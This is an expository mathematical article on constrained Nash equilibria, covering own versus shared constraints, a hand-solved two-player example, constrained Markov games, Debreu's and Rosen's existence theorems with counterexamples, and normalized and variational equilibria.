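# Constrained Nash Equilibria: Definition, Existence and Approximation When Deviations Must Stay Feasible

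## What a constrained Nash equilibrium is

In game theory, a constrained Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every player meets its constraints and no player can do better by switching alone to another strategy that also meets them. It extends the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept for situations in which players pursue their own goals and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. The extension covers cases in which other players' choices also change what a player may do. For example, when countries share an emissions cap or users share a communication link, the more one takes, the less remains for the rest.

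The economist Gérard Debreu introduced the idea in 1952, two years after John Nash's first paper on equilibrium. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Debreu built on it to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium. For about forty years hardly anyone but economists and game theorists worked on it. In their survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) date its spread into engineering and optimisation to the 1990s. In 2000 Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz extended the idea to constrained Markov games, which run over many steps, with the players' actions at each step changing the situation they face next.

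### Players, strategies and Nash equilibrium

In the simplest kind of game, all players choose once, at the same time. Each player i has a set Xᵢ of strategies and a reward uᵢ(x) that depends on the strategy profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the list of all players' choices. The notation x₋ᵢ stands for the profile without player i's entry, so (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is the profile in which player i plays yᵢ and the others play as before.

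When a player has finitely many actions, such as "go" and "wait", game theorists normally let it randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action. If there are two actions, a number between 0 and 1 describes the strategy. If there are three, a point in a triangle describes it, and each corner of the triangle puts probability 1 on one action. The strategy sets in Nash's original games are all convex and flat-sided like these (*Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, 2025). Players who randomise compare expected rewards, and a player's expected reward is linear in its own probabilities when the others' probabilities are fixed.

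A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all the others stay put. A profile x is a Nash equilibrium if no unilateral deviation raises the reward of the player who makes it:

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every player i and every yᵢ in Xᵢ.

The condition covers only deviations by a single player, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if two players would both gain by deviating together. No time passes in a one-shot game, so calling the profile "stable" means only that no player who expects it has a reason to deviate alone.

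### The feasible response set

Now add constraints. Write Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) for the strategies in Xᵢ that satisfy player i's constraints when the others play x₋ᵢ. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, call this the feasible response set. A profile x is a constrained Nash equilibrium if

- xᵢ lies in Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) for every player i, and
- uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x) for every player i and every yᵢ in Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

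In a constrained Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy solves that player's own constrained optimisation problem, given the other players' strategies. Player 1's solution enters player 2's constraints and vice versa, so an equilibrium is a strategy profile that solves all the problems simultaneously.

Under this definition, a constraint can remove equilibria by ruling out profiles. It can also create equilibria by ruling out deviations, because a switch that would break the deviator's constraint does not disqualify a profile, however much the deviator would gain.

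The feasible response set can also be empty, which cannot happen in an ordinary game. If all countries but one together emit more than the common cap, the last country cannot bring the total back under it. Theorems that guarantee an equilibrium therefore need assumptions beyond Nash's. Debreu's theorem, for example, assumes that every player has a feasible response whatever the others do.

### Own constraints and shared constraints

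If Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is the same set whatever the other players do, the game is still an ordinary one with fixed strategy sets. For example, a rule that a player may use action 2 at most half the time shortens that player's range of mixed strategies from [0, 1] to [0, 1/2], and Nash's definition applies unchanged to the shorter range.

A player's own constraint restricts only that player, though whether it is satisfied may depend on everyone's strategies. In Arrow and Debreu's model, each consumer must stay within a budget, and a fictitious player called the market participant sets the prices that determine what the budget can buy. The market participant can change prices without checking whether each consumer's current basket is still affordable. Facchinei and Kanzow give a more recent example from telecommunications, in which telephone wires bundled in one cable interfere with each other. Each wire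 is treated as a player that must reach a required transmission rate using as little power as possible. More power on one wire lowers the rate on its neighbours. A deviation that pushes a neighbour below its required rate is still feasible, because that requirement constrains only the neighbour.

A shared constraint is a single condition that all players must respect. Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, use an emissions cap as their introductory example. If the cap is e and the other countries emit e₋ᵢ in total, country i may emit anything from 0 to e − e₋ᵢ. A feasible deviation by one country keeps the total within the cap, so the whole profile stays feasible.

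The same list of constraints can be treated as own constraints or as shared constraints. Suppose each player j has a condition gⱼ(x) ≤ 0. Player i's deviations only have to satisfy gᵢ if the constraints are own constraints, but have to satisfy every player's condition if they are shared. The two games have the same profiles that satisfy all the conditions, but differ in which deviations a profile has to withstand to be an equilibrium.

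Braouezec and Kiani prove that every equilibrium under own constraints remains an equilibrium when the players share them. An equilibrium under own constraints satisfies everybody's constraints, so it is feasible in the shared game too. Every deviation open to a player in the shared game was also open under own constraints, and none of those was profitable.

The converse fails, and sharing constraints can turn a single equilibrium into infinitely many. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each wants its own number to be small. Player 1 must keep the sum x₁ + x₂ at or below 1, and player 2 must keep it at or above 1/2. When each player faces only its own constraint, player 1 picks 0, since a small number never pushes the sum above 1, and player 2 must then pick 1/2. The only equilibrium is (0, 1/2). If the players share the constraints, player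 1 must also keep the sum at or above 1/2, and every pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 becomes an equilibrium, including (1/2, 0), where player 1 alone brings the sum up to 1/2.

So the choice between own and shared constraints is a substantive claim about the situation being modelled. Braouezec and Kiani read sharing as a binding agreement or a regulation, under which players give up moves that would violate only another player's constraint. Altman and Solan (2009), in *Constrained Games*, point out more generally that each player's rewards and constraints are not enough to define an equilibrium. A modeller must also specify how much each player values the others meeting their constraints, and they work through three different attitudes.

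### A game small enough to solve by hand

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, constructed a two-player game that illustrates most of this in a few lines of algebra. They built it to show that Lagrangian duality, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, can fail in constrained games. Each player chooses action 1 or action 2. Both receive a reward of 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they choose differently. The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and 0 otherwise. The players share one constraint, that the expected cost be at most 1/2.

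Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses action 2, and q the probability that player 2 does. The players randomise independently, so the expected reward is

3(1 − p)(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q + 2p(1 − q) + 4pq = 3 − p − q + 3pq,

and the constraint is pq ≤ 1/2.

In the unconstrained game, the reward can be written as (3 − q) + p(3q − 1). If q is below 1/3, the factor 3q − 1 is negative, so player 1's best choice is p = 0. If q is above 1/3, the best choice is p = 1. If q is exactly 1/3, every p is equally good. The same holds for player 2 with p and q exchanged, so the game has three Nash equilibria: (0, 0) with reward 3, (1/3, 1/3) with reward 8/3, and (1, 1) with reward 4.

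The constraint excludes (1, 1), where the expected cost is 1. It leaves player 1 free to choose any p as long as q is at most 1/2, and caps p at 1/(2q) once q is larger. Since p = 0 is always allowed, the feasible response set is never empty. Player 1's best feasible responses are now:

- p = 0 if q < 1/3
- any p from 0 to 1 if q = 1/3
- p = 1 if 1/3 < q ≤ 1/2
- p = 1/(2q), the largest feasible value, if q > 1/2

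An equilibrium is a pair in which each number is a best feasible response to the other, so we can find the equilibria by checking each entry in the list.

If q < 1/3, then p = 0. Player 2's best response to p = 0 is q = 0, which gives (0, 0).

If q = 1/3, any p is a best response for player 1, but q = 1/3 is a best response for player 2 only when p = 1/3. If p is smaller, player 2's best response is q = 0, and if p is larger, it is at least 1/2. The only equilibrium with q = 1/3 is therefore (1/3, 1/3).

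If 1/3 < q ≤ 1/2, then p = 1. Player 2's best response to p = 1 is the largest q the constraint permits, which is 1/2, so (1, 1/2) is an equilibrium.

If q > 1/2, then p = 1/(2q), which lies between 1/2 and 1. Player 2 therefore wants the largest feasible q, which is 1/(2p), its current value. Neither player can gain by a feasible deviation, so every such pair is an equilibrium.

The complete set of equilibria is thus (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3), and the curve pq = 1/2 with p and q both between 1/2 and 1. The constraint replaces the best equilibrium with a continuum. On the curve, the reward simplifies to 9/2 − (p + q). It rises from 3 at the two ends, (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), to 9/2 − √2 ≈ 3.09 at the midpoint, p = q = √½ ≈ 0.71.

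That middle point is also the best the players can do with independent randomisation under the constraint. In a game with a common reward, the best feasible pair must be an equilibrium, because a profitable feasible deviation would lead to a better feasible pair.

Both players prefer the middle of the curve to (1, 1/2), and they have no conflict of interest, yet neither can improve on (1, 1/2) alone. Player 2 would like to raise q, but the constraint is already tight. Player 1 could make room by lowering p from 1 to 0.9, which would cut the common reward from 3 to 2.95. If player 2 then raised q to 0.556, the reward would rise to about 3.04. The point (1, 1/2) is still an equilibrium because the equilibrium condition covers only moves that one player makes alone.

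The equilibria also depend on who has to obey the constraint. Suppose that pq ≤ 1/2 constrains only player 1. Player 2's best response to any p above 1/3 is then q = 1, and player 1's best response to that is p = 1/2. Only the endpoint (1/2, 1) of the curve remains an equilibrium, which is consistent with Braouezec and Kiani's result that every equilibrium under own constraints is also an equilibrium under shared ones. Now suppose instead that each player has a fixed quota and may choose action 2 with probability at most √½. This also guarantees pq ≤ 1/2, but it makes the game an ordinary one, and the only equilibrium left on the curve is its middle point, p = q = √½.

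| Rule | Equilibria (p, q) besides (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3) | Reward there |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Fixed quotas: p ≤ √½ and q ≤ √½ | (√½, √½) | about 3.09 |
| pq ≤ 1/2 as player 1's own constraint | (1/2, 1) | 3 |
| pq ≤ 1/2 as a shared constraint | all pairs with pq = 1/2 and p, q between 1/2 and 1 | 3 to about 3.09 |

The feasible region of this game is not convex, even though each player's feasible responses form an interval. The pairs (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) are feasible, but their midpoint, (3/4, 3/4), is not feasible because its expected cost is 9/16. As Jordan and Kamgarpour note, such regions arise naturally whenever players use mixed strategies in matrix games with constraints of this kind, and are one reason classical existence proofs do not carry over directly.

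### Constrained Markov games

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, players interact repeatedly, and their actions affect the state of the game. At each step t, the players see the current state sₜ and choose actions at the same time. The state and their joint action aₜ determine each player's reward, rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ), and the probability of each possible next state. For cars at an intersection, the state would include their positions and speeds, and the actions would be to accelerate, brake or wait.

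In a constrained Markov game, the joint action aₜ in state sₜ produces a cost cᵢᵏ(sₜ, aₜ) for each constraint k of player i, in addition to the rewards. With a single player, the model becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises a reward subject to bounds on expected long-run costs.

A strategy in such a game is usually called a policy. *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) uses the most general form, in which a policy assigns probabilities to the player's actions after every possible history, meaning all past states, all past joint actions and the present state. A stationary policy assigns these probabilities based only on the present state and uses the same rule at every stage. In a game with two states and two actions per player, two numbers describe a player's stationary policy, while a general policy needs a number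 for each of infinitely many histories.

Players judge a profile of policies π by its discounted reward,

Rᵢ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r at step 1 + γ · r at step 2 + γ² · r at step 3 + … ],

where r is player i's reward at the step in question, E denotes the expected value, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The factor 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so a player who receives 5 at every step has a discounted reward of 5. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and the first ten together about 65 per cent of the total. The discounted cost Cᵢᵏ(π) follows the same formula with cᵢᵏ in place of the reward, and player i's constraints are

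Cᵢᵏ(π) ≤ κᵢᵏ for every k,

with a fixed threshold κᵢᵏ for each.

The definition of equilibrium carries over almost word for word. The feasible response set Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) contains all policies of player i, including history-dependent ones, that satisfy player i's constraints when the others follow π₋ᵢ. A profile π is a constrained Nash equilibrium of the Markov game if, for every player i, πᵢ lies in Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) and no policy in Fᵢ(π₋ᵢ) gives player i a higher discounted reward than Rᵢ(π). In Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's formulation, players minimise a cost instead, and a change of sign converts one form into the other without changing the equilibria.

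It matters that deviations may use the whole history. An equilibrium in stationary policies is then a profile of simple rules that nobody can beat even with unlimited memory. If the definition allowed only stationary deviations, a profile could pass the test merely because the better reply needed a memory that the definition had ruled out. (For discounted games of this kind the worry turns out to be harmless, because an agent facing stationary opponents is solving a CMDP, and a stationary policy is among the best solutions of a CMDP.)

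The constraints apply to expected costs, so they are weaker than a safety rule in the everyday sense. The two-player example is a Markov game with one state and one step. At every point on its curve of equilibria, the players choose the costly pair of actions half the time. The constraint limits how often this pair occurs but does not prevent it. If the rule were that the costly pair must never occur, so that pq = 0, the only equilibrium would be (0, 0). In a longer game, the expectation is also taken over the random starting state and everything that follows, so a policy may incur high costs after an unlikely turn of events if its costs are low enough elsewhere.

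In some constrained games each player has its own constraints, and in others all players share them. Both kinds are often called "constrained Markov games", but a theorem about one kind need not hold for the other. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak give each player its own constraints. They mention network users, such as audio applications, who each want to lose as little data as possible while keeping their own delay within a bound, though that delay depends on everybody's traffic. Alatur and colleagues let all agents share every constraint, because their leading example is collision avoidance, where the actions of all the cars at an intersection determine whether a crash happens. They also use a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, and their policies may depend on the state and the step number but not on earlier events.

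### Other names for the same idea

The concept has different names in different fields. Debreu used the term "social equilibrium" in 1952, and Arrow and Debreu called the underlying game an "abstract economy". Computer scientists still use Debreu's term. Kapron and Samieefar (2023), for example, write of "constrained or social equilibria" in *The Computational Complexity of Equilibria with Strategic Constraints*. In optimisation and control, the usual name is "generalized Nash equilibrium", and the problem of finding one is called the generalized Nash equilibrium problem, or GNEP. Alatur and colleagues describe their definition as extending this concept to Markov games.

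The term "pseudo-game" began as a criticism. The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that an abstract economy is not a game, because each player must know the others' strategies to know which of its own are feasible, so nobody can choose first. He concluded that the model was useful only for proving existence theorems. The objection has force if one imagines people who choose simultaneously and satisfy the constraints only by chance. Facchinei and Kanzow reply that this picture is too narrow. Some mechanism outside the model may keep the players within the constraints, and in many engineering applications there are no actual players. In the telephone-cable example, a single operator computes the equilibrium and sets the power levels to match, because engineers regard the equilibrium as a sensible way to divide power among the wires.

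A narrower, related concept is the "variational" equilibrium, which solves a single system of inequalities over the whole set of feasible profiles. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) restates the standard result that, in convex games with shared constraints, every variational equilibrium is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Facchinei and Kanzow's first example shows that the reverse need not hold. Two players must keep x₁ + x₂ at or below 1. Player 1's loss is (x₁ − 1)² and player 2's is (x₂ − 1/2)². Every pair (a, 1 − a) with a between 1/2 and 1 is an equilibrium, but the only variational one is (3/4, 1/4), where slightly raising the bound would be worth the same to both players.

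In computer science, the "constrained existence problem" is the question of whether a game has an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies in a given interval. It differs from the existence of a constrained Nash equilibrium because the payoff intervals do not limit what a deviating player may do. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025) use the phrase in this sense in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*.

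## Existence in one-shot games, from Debreu (1952) to Rosen (1965)

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. With constraints, an equilibrium may not exist, even for two players with two actions each. Debreu's theorem of 1952 guarantees one in games where every player always has a feasible response and the set of feasible responses changes gradually as the others change their play. J. B. Rosen's theorem of 1965 guarantees one when the players share constraints and the feasible profiles form a convex set. Both proofs use the same fixed-point theorem but apply it to different maps, and each result covers games that the other does not.

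### Debreu's theorem

Debreu's theorem applies to a game if, for every player i:

- the strategy set Xᵢ is a non-empty, convex and compact (closed and bounded) subset of Euclidean space
- the reward uᵢ is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in player i's own strategy, which means that a strategy lying between two others earns at least as much as the worse of them
- the feasible response set Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is non-empty and convex for every x₋ᵢ, and varies continuously with x₋ᵢ

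Every such game has a constrained Nash equilibrium.

Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, state the theorem in this form. Debreu's original version is more general because it requires the sets only to be contractible (roughly, continuously shrinkable to a point) rather than convex. Debreu (2013), in the reissue of *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, notes that the result includes Nash's theorem as a special case and the older theorem on two-player zero-sum games as an even narrower one.

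Nash did not have to assume the conditions on strategy sets and rewards because, as Dasgupta and Maskin (2015) explain in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, they hold automatically for mixed strategies over finitely many actions. If the constraints bound expected costs, Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is automatically convex too, because a player's expected cost is linear in that player's own probabilities. In such games, a modeller only has to check that a feasible response always exists and that the set of feasible responses varies continuously.

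Arrow and Debreu proved that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, with prices at which every firm maximises its profit, every consumer buys the best bundle it can afford, and no good is in excess demand. Because budgets depend on prices, they used a game with constraints, whose players are the consumers, the firms and a market participant who chooses non-negative prices p that add up to 1. The market participant's reward is p · z, the value at those prices of the excess demand z, which lists demand minus supply for each good.

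This reward makes the markets clear. Consumers always want more of something, so they spend their whole income, and the total value of excess demand is zero at an equilibrium. The market participant could put the entire price on any single good h and receive zₕ. Since that cannot beat zero, zₕ ≤ 0, so no good is in excess demand. The terms pₕzₕ are then all zero or negative and add up to zero, so each of them is zero, and any good in excess supply has a price of zero. An equilibrium of the game is therefore an equilibrium of the economy. (The original choice sets are unbounded. Arrow and Debreu first confine them to a large box, apply the theorem there, and then show that the box does not affect the equilibrium.)

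### What continuity means for a set of responses

When a player's feasible set depends on the other players' choices, it can jump in two ways, and continuity rules out both. Suppose the others' strategies form a sequence x₋ᵢ(1), x₋ᵢ(2), … that converges to x₋ᵢ.

When the strategy sets are compact and the response sets are closed, Fᵢ is upper semicontinuous if limits of feasible responses remain feasible. That is, if x₋ᵢ(m) approaches x₋ᵢ, yᵢ(m) approaches yᵢ, and yᵢ(m) is feasible against x₋ᵢ(m) for every m, then yᵢ is feasible against x₋ᵢ. This is equivalent to Fᵢ having a closed graph, where the graph is the set of all pairs of a profile x₋ᵢ and a response feasible against it.

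Lower semicontinuity means that the set of feasible responses does not suddenly gain members in the limit. If x₋ᵢ(m) converges to x₋ᵢ and yᵢ is feasible against x₋ᵢ, then there are responses yᵢ(m), each feasible against x₋ᵢ(m), that converge to yᵢ.

The literature uses "continuous" in different ways for set-valued functions. Arrow and Debreu use it to mean lower semicontinuous, and list the closed graph as a separate hypothesis.

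Upper semicontinuity is rarely a problem, since constraints of the form gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 with gᵢ continuous still hold in the limit. Lower semicontinuity can fail in ordinary models, including Arrow and Debreu's own. For example, suppose a consumer owns only one loaf of bread, and the price of bread is b and the price of wine is 1 − b. At any positive b, however small, the consumer can afford at most one loaf, but at b = 0 bread is free and the consumer can have ten.

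The jump disappears if the consumer also owns one unit of wine. Its income is then b + (1 − b) = 1 at all prices, so it can afford 1/b loaves, which is more than ten once b falls below 1/10. Arrow and Debreu therefore assume in their first theorem that every consumer can supply a positive amount of every good. They call this assumption "clearly unrealistic", and their second theorem requires only that each consumer can supply some type of labour that is always productive.

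### The fixed-point proof

Let Bᵢ(x₋ᵢ) be the set of player i's best replies to x₋ᵢ, meaning the strategies in Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) that maximize player i's payoff. The proof shows that this set has three properties, then applies a fixed-point theorem.

A best reply always exists. The set Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is non-empty by assumption. Applying upper semicontinuity to a sequence in which the others' strategies stay constant shows that it is closed. Since it lies in the compact set Xᵢ, it is also compact, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on a non-empty compact set.

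The best replies form a convex set. Suppose yᵢ and zᵢ are best replies, so both earn the maximum reward v. Any point between them is feasible because Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) is convex, and it earns at least v because the reward is quasi-concave. Since v is the maximum, the point earns exactly v and is also a best reply.

The best replies also have a closed graph, and this is where Debreu's argument goes beyond Nash's. Let x₋ᵢ(m) approach x₋ᵢ, let yᵢ(m) be a best reply to x₋ᵢ(m), and let yᵢ(m) approach yᵢ. We have to show that yᵢ is a best reply to x₋ᵢ. Upper semicontinuity makes yᵢ feasible. Now suppose that some response zᵢ in Fᵢ(x₋ᵢ) earned strictly more than yᵢ against x₋ᵢ. By lower semicontinuity, there are responses zᵢ(m), feasible against x₋ᵢ(m), that approach zᵢ. Because rewards are continuous, zᵢ(m) would earn more than yᵢ(m) against x₋ᵢ(m) once m is large, which contradicts the choice of yᵢ(m) as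 a best reply.

Without lower semicontinuity, zᵢ might be a better response that becomes available only at the limit. The player would then switch abruptly, so the graph of best replies would not be closed and an equilibrium might not exist.

The last step uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Debreu (1975) states it for a non-empty, compact, convex set D in Euclidean space and a rule that assigns to each point of D a non-empty convex subset of D. If the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own assigned subset. When D is an interval, the graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a gap, so it must meet the diagonal. Convexity fills in the vertical jumps. In the two-player pq game solved by hand earlier, for example, the best reply jumps from 0 to 1 when the other player's probability passes 1/3. At 1/3 itself every probability is a best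 reply, so a vertical segment joins the two pieces of the graph.

To apply Kakutani's theorem to the game, let D be the set X of all strategy profiles, and assign to each profile x the set B₁(x₋₁) × … × Bₙ(x₋ₙ). The theorem gives a profile x in which every xᵢ is a best reply to x₋ᵢ. Best replies are feasible by definition, so x is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

The map has to be defined on all of X because simultaneous best replies can lead from a feasible profile to an infeasible one. In the pq game, (1/2, 1/2) has an expected cost of 1/4, below the bound of 1/2. Each player's best feasible reply is to raise its probability to 1. If both do so, the profile becomes (1, 1), which has a cost of 1, and the map must assign best replies to that profile too. This is why Debreu assumes that each player has a feasible response to everything the others might play, including combinations that are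 not part of any feasible profile.

### Room to spare

Lower semicontinuity is awkward to check directly, but Arrow and Debreu use a shortcut for the budget set. They take a bundle that costs the consumer's entire income and mix in a little of a cheaper bundle. The mixture costs strictly less than the income, so it stays affordable when prices change slightly.

The same argument works for any constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 that are continuous and convex in the player's own strategy. Suppose sᵢ meets them all strictly against x₋ᵢ, so that gᵢ(sᵢ, x₋ᵢ) < 0, and let zᵢ be any feasible response. The mixture (1 − λ)zᵢ + λsᵢ also meets them strictly for every λ in (0, 1]. It therefore remains feasible when the others change their strategies slightly, and a small enough λ brings it as close to zᵢ as we like, which is what lower semicontinuity requires.

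The one-shot version of the Slater condition requires that, whatever the others play, each player have a response that satisfies the constraints strictly. This guarantees that each player's feasible set is non-empty and lower semicontinuous in the others' strategies. The condition fails for the consumer who owns only bread when bread is free, because the consumer's income is then zero and no bundle costs less than zero.

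### Two games without an equilibrium

Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example of a game with linear objectives and constraints but no equilibrium. Each of two players chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as small as possible. Player 1's constraint is x₂ ≥ 1/2, and player 2's is x₁ ≥ 1/2, so each constraint depends only on the other player's choice.

In a feasible profile, both numbers are at least 1/2. But player 1's own number does not appear in its constraint, so it can drop to 0 without violating anything, and it gains by doing so. No feasible profile is therefore an equilibrium. The violated hypothesis is non-emptiness. If x₂ is at least 1/2, player 1 may choose anything in [0, 1], and if x₂ is smaller, nothing player 1 does can satisfy its constraint. (The published proof lists the response set as [1/2, 1], a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

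If the players instead share both constraints, neither may drop below 1/2, and (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium. In the original game, a player's constraint does not protect that player, because only the other player can satisfy it and is not required to.

An equilibrium may not exist even when every player always has a feasible response. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [0, 1]. Player 1 earns x and must keep xy ≤ 0. Player 2 earns y(2x − 1) and has no constraint. Player 1 can always comply by choosing x = 0, so its feasible response set is never empty. The set is {0} when y > 0 and [0, 1] when y = 0, so it is always convex and, as a function of y, has a closed graph.

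This game has no equilibrium. If y > 0, player 1 must choose x = 0, and player 2 then earns −y and prefers y = 0. If y = 0, the constraint no longer restricts player 1, who chooses x = 1, and player 2 then earns y and prefers y = 1.

Lower semicontinuity fails at y = 0. The response x = 1 is feasible there, but for y = 1/m only x = 0 is feasible, however large m is. The closed-graph step of the proof also fails. The best reply to y = 1/m is 0 for every m, so these replies converge to 0, but the best reply to y = 0 is 1.

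Randomising does not restore an equilibrium, because x and y can already be read as the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose "on" rather than "off". Player 1 earns 1 whenever it chooses "on". Player 2 earns 1 if both choose "on", loses 1 if it alone does, and earns 0 otherwise. The constraint is that the probability of both choosing "on" must be zero. Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium for every finite game without constraints, but here a single constraint on an expected cost rules one out. With any positive threshold in place of 0, x = 0 would satisfy the constraint with strict inequality, and an equilibrium would exist.

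Debreu's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If player 2's payoff were −y, player 1's feasible responses would jump in the same way, and (1, 0) would still be an equilibrium.

### Rosen's theorem for shared constraints

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proves existence for games with shared constraints. Let K be the set of profiles that satisfy these constraints. If K is non-empty, compact and convex, and each player's reward is continuous in the whole profile and concave in that player's own strategy, then a constrained Nash equilibrium exists.

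Optimisation researchers call such constraints jointly convex, because K must be convex as a set of whole profiles. This is a stronger condition than requiring each player's feasible responses to form a convex set when the others' strategies are fixed. But the theorem drops the assumption that a player always has a feasible response. It therefore covers the emissions cap, where the feasible profiles form a convex set but a country may have no feasible response.

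The proof avoids moving response sets altogether. For a profile x in K, consider all profiles y in K and add up what each player would earn by switching alone from xᵢ to yᵢ:

S(x, y) = u₁(y₁, x₋₁) + u₂(y₂, x₋₂) + … + uₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ).

The proof maps each x in K to the set of profiles y in K that maximise S(x, y). Since K does not depend on x, this map has a closed graph without any semicontinuity assumption. Each set of maximisers is convex because S is concave in y. Quasi-concave rewards would not be enough, since a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave. By Kakutani's theorem, some x in K is among its own maximisers.

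This x is an equilibrium. Suppose player i could gain by a feasible switch to yᵢ. Since the constraints are shared, the profile (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) would lie in K. Choosing it as y would raise player i's term in S(x, y) and leave the other terms unchanged, which contradicts that y = x maximises S(x, y) over K.

That last argument fails in Jordan and Kamgarpour's example because the players do not share a constraint, even though the set K of feasible profiles is convex. K is the square of pairs with both numbers at least 1/2, and the fixed point is (1/2, 1/2). Player 1's switch to 0 satisfies player 1's own constraint but takes the profile out of K, so the maximisation over K excludes it.

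The sum S is a version of the Nikaido–Isoda function. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, describe its use with shared constraints as trading regularity for structure. The trade matters most in infinite-dimensional games, such as energy markets in which partial differential equations describe how gas or electricity flows through a network. Lower semicontinuity is hard to verify in these games, which Bongarti and Hintermüller see as one reason modellers so often choose shared constraints. This reason is slightly uncomfortable because sharing constraints also changes which deviations count.

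### Normalized equilibria

A game with shared constraints usually has a continuum of equilibria, and Rosen gave a way to select among them. It uses Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the players share one constraint g(x) ≤ 0, and leave aside any other limits on their strategies. When player i maximises its reward subject to that constraint, there is, under mild technical conditions, a number λᵢ ≥ 0 with

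∇ᵢuᵢ(x) = λᵢ ∇ᵢg(x),

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to player i's own strategy. The multiplier λᵢ is zero if the constraint is slack. Otherwise it measures how fast player i's reward would rise if the bound were loosened slightly for that player alone, which is why economists call it a shadow price. Since each player solves its own problem, the multipliers can differ from player to player.

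In a normalized equilibrium, the players' multipliers λᵢ satisfy λᵢ = λ/rᵢ, where r₁, …, rₙ are chosen positive weights and λ is the same for everyone. A player with a larger weight therefore has a smaller multiplier. Under Rosen's assumptions, such an equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights, provided the multipliers exist. The proof is the same as before, with the sum S replaced by r₁u₁(y₁, x₋₁) + … + rₙuₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ).

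Facchinei and Kanzow's example, with squared losses around the targets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1/2, shows the effect of the weights. At each equilibrium (a, 1 − a), with a between 1/2 and 1, the multipliers are λ₁ = 2(1 − a) and λ₂ = 2a − 1, twice the amount by which each player misses its target. Equal weights give a = 3/4, and both players miss by 1/4. Weights r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1 give a = 7/8, where player 1 misses by 1/8 and player 2 by 3/8. Every equilibrium is a normalized equilibrium for some positive weights, except the two end points, where one player reaches its target exactly.

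Rosen also found a condition under which each set of weights picks out exactly one equilibrium, known as diagonal strict concavity. For any two different profiles x and y in K,

Σᵢ rᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ) · (∇ᵢuᵢ(y) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)) > 0.

To prove uniqueness, suppose x and y are distinct normalized equilibria for the same weights. Moving from x towards y cannot raise the weighted sum, so Σᵢ rᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) · ∇ᵢuᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum in Rosen's condition is at most zero, which contradicts the condition. The example with the two targets satisfies the condition for all positive weights, so it has infinitely many equilibria but only one for each choice of weights. Rosen also proved that, under a somewhat stronger condition, players who continuously adjust their strategies along their own gradients while staying within the constraints converge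 to that equilibrium from any feasible starting point.

Rosen's theorem does not cover the pq game, because the game's feasible region is not convex. Debreu's theorem does, since p = 0 satisfies player 1's constraint strictly whatever q is, and q = 0 does the same for player 2. Multipliers can still be defined at the equilibria. The common reward 3 − p − q + 3pq has derivative 3q − 1 in p, and the cost pq has derivative q, so on the curve of equilibria player 1's multiplier is (3q − 1)/q = 3 − 1/q. Player 2's is 3 − 1/p. These are equal only if p = q, so requiring a common multiplier selects the middle of the curve, p = q = √½, where the common reward is also highest.

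That outcome is partly due to the symmetry of the game. Requiring a common multiplier does not exclude the equilibria (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3), where the constraint is slack and both multipliers are zero, and it does not in general select the best equilibrium.

### How variational equilibria are used and studied in 2026

Most recent work uses equal weights, and hence a common multiplier for each shared constraint. The standard definition does not mention multipliers. A profile x* in K is a variational equilibrium if

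Σᵢ ∇ᵢuᵢ(x*) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*) ≤ 0 for every x in K.

With concave rewards and a convex K, these are exactly the fixed points in Rosen's proof with equal weights, so that proof also shows that a variational equilibrium exists. Without convexity, a point can have a common multiplier without solving the variational inequality. The middle of the curve in the pq game is an example. The two slopes there are equal and positive, so the inequality requires that no feasible pair have a larger sum than p + q = √2 ≈ 1.41, but (1, 1/2) is feasible and has a sum of 1.5.

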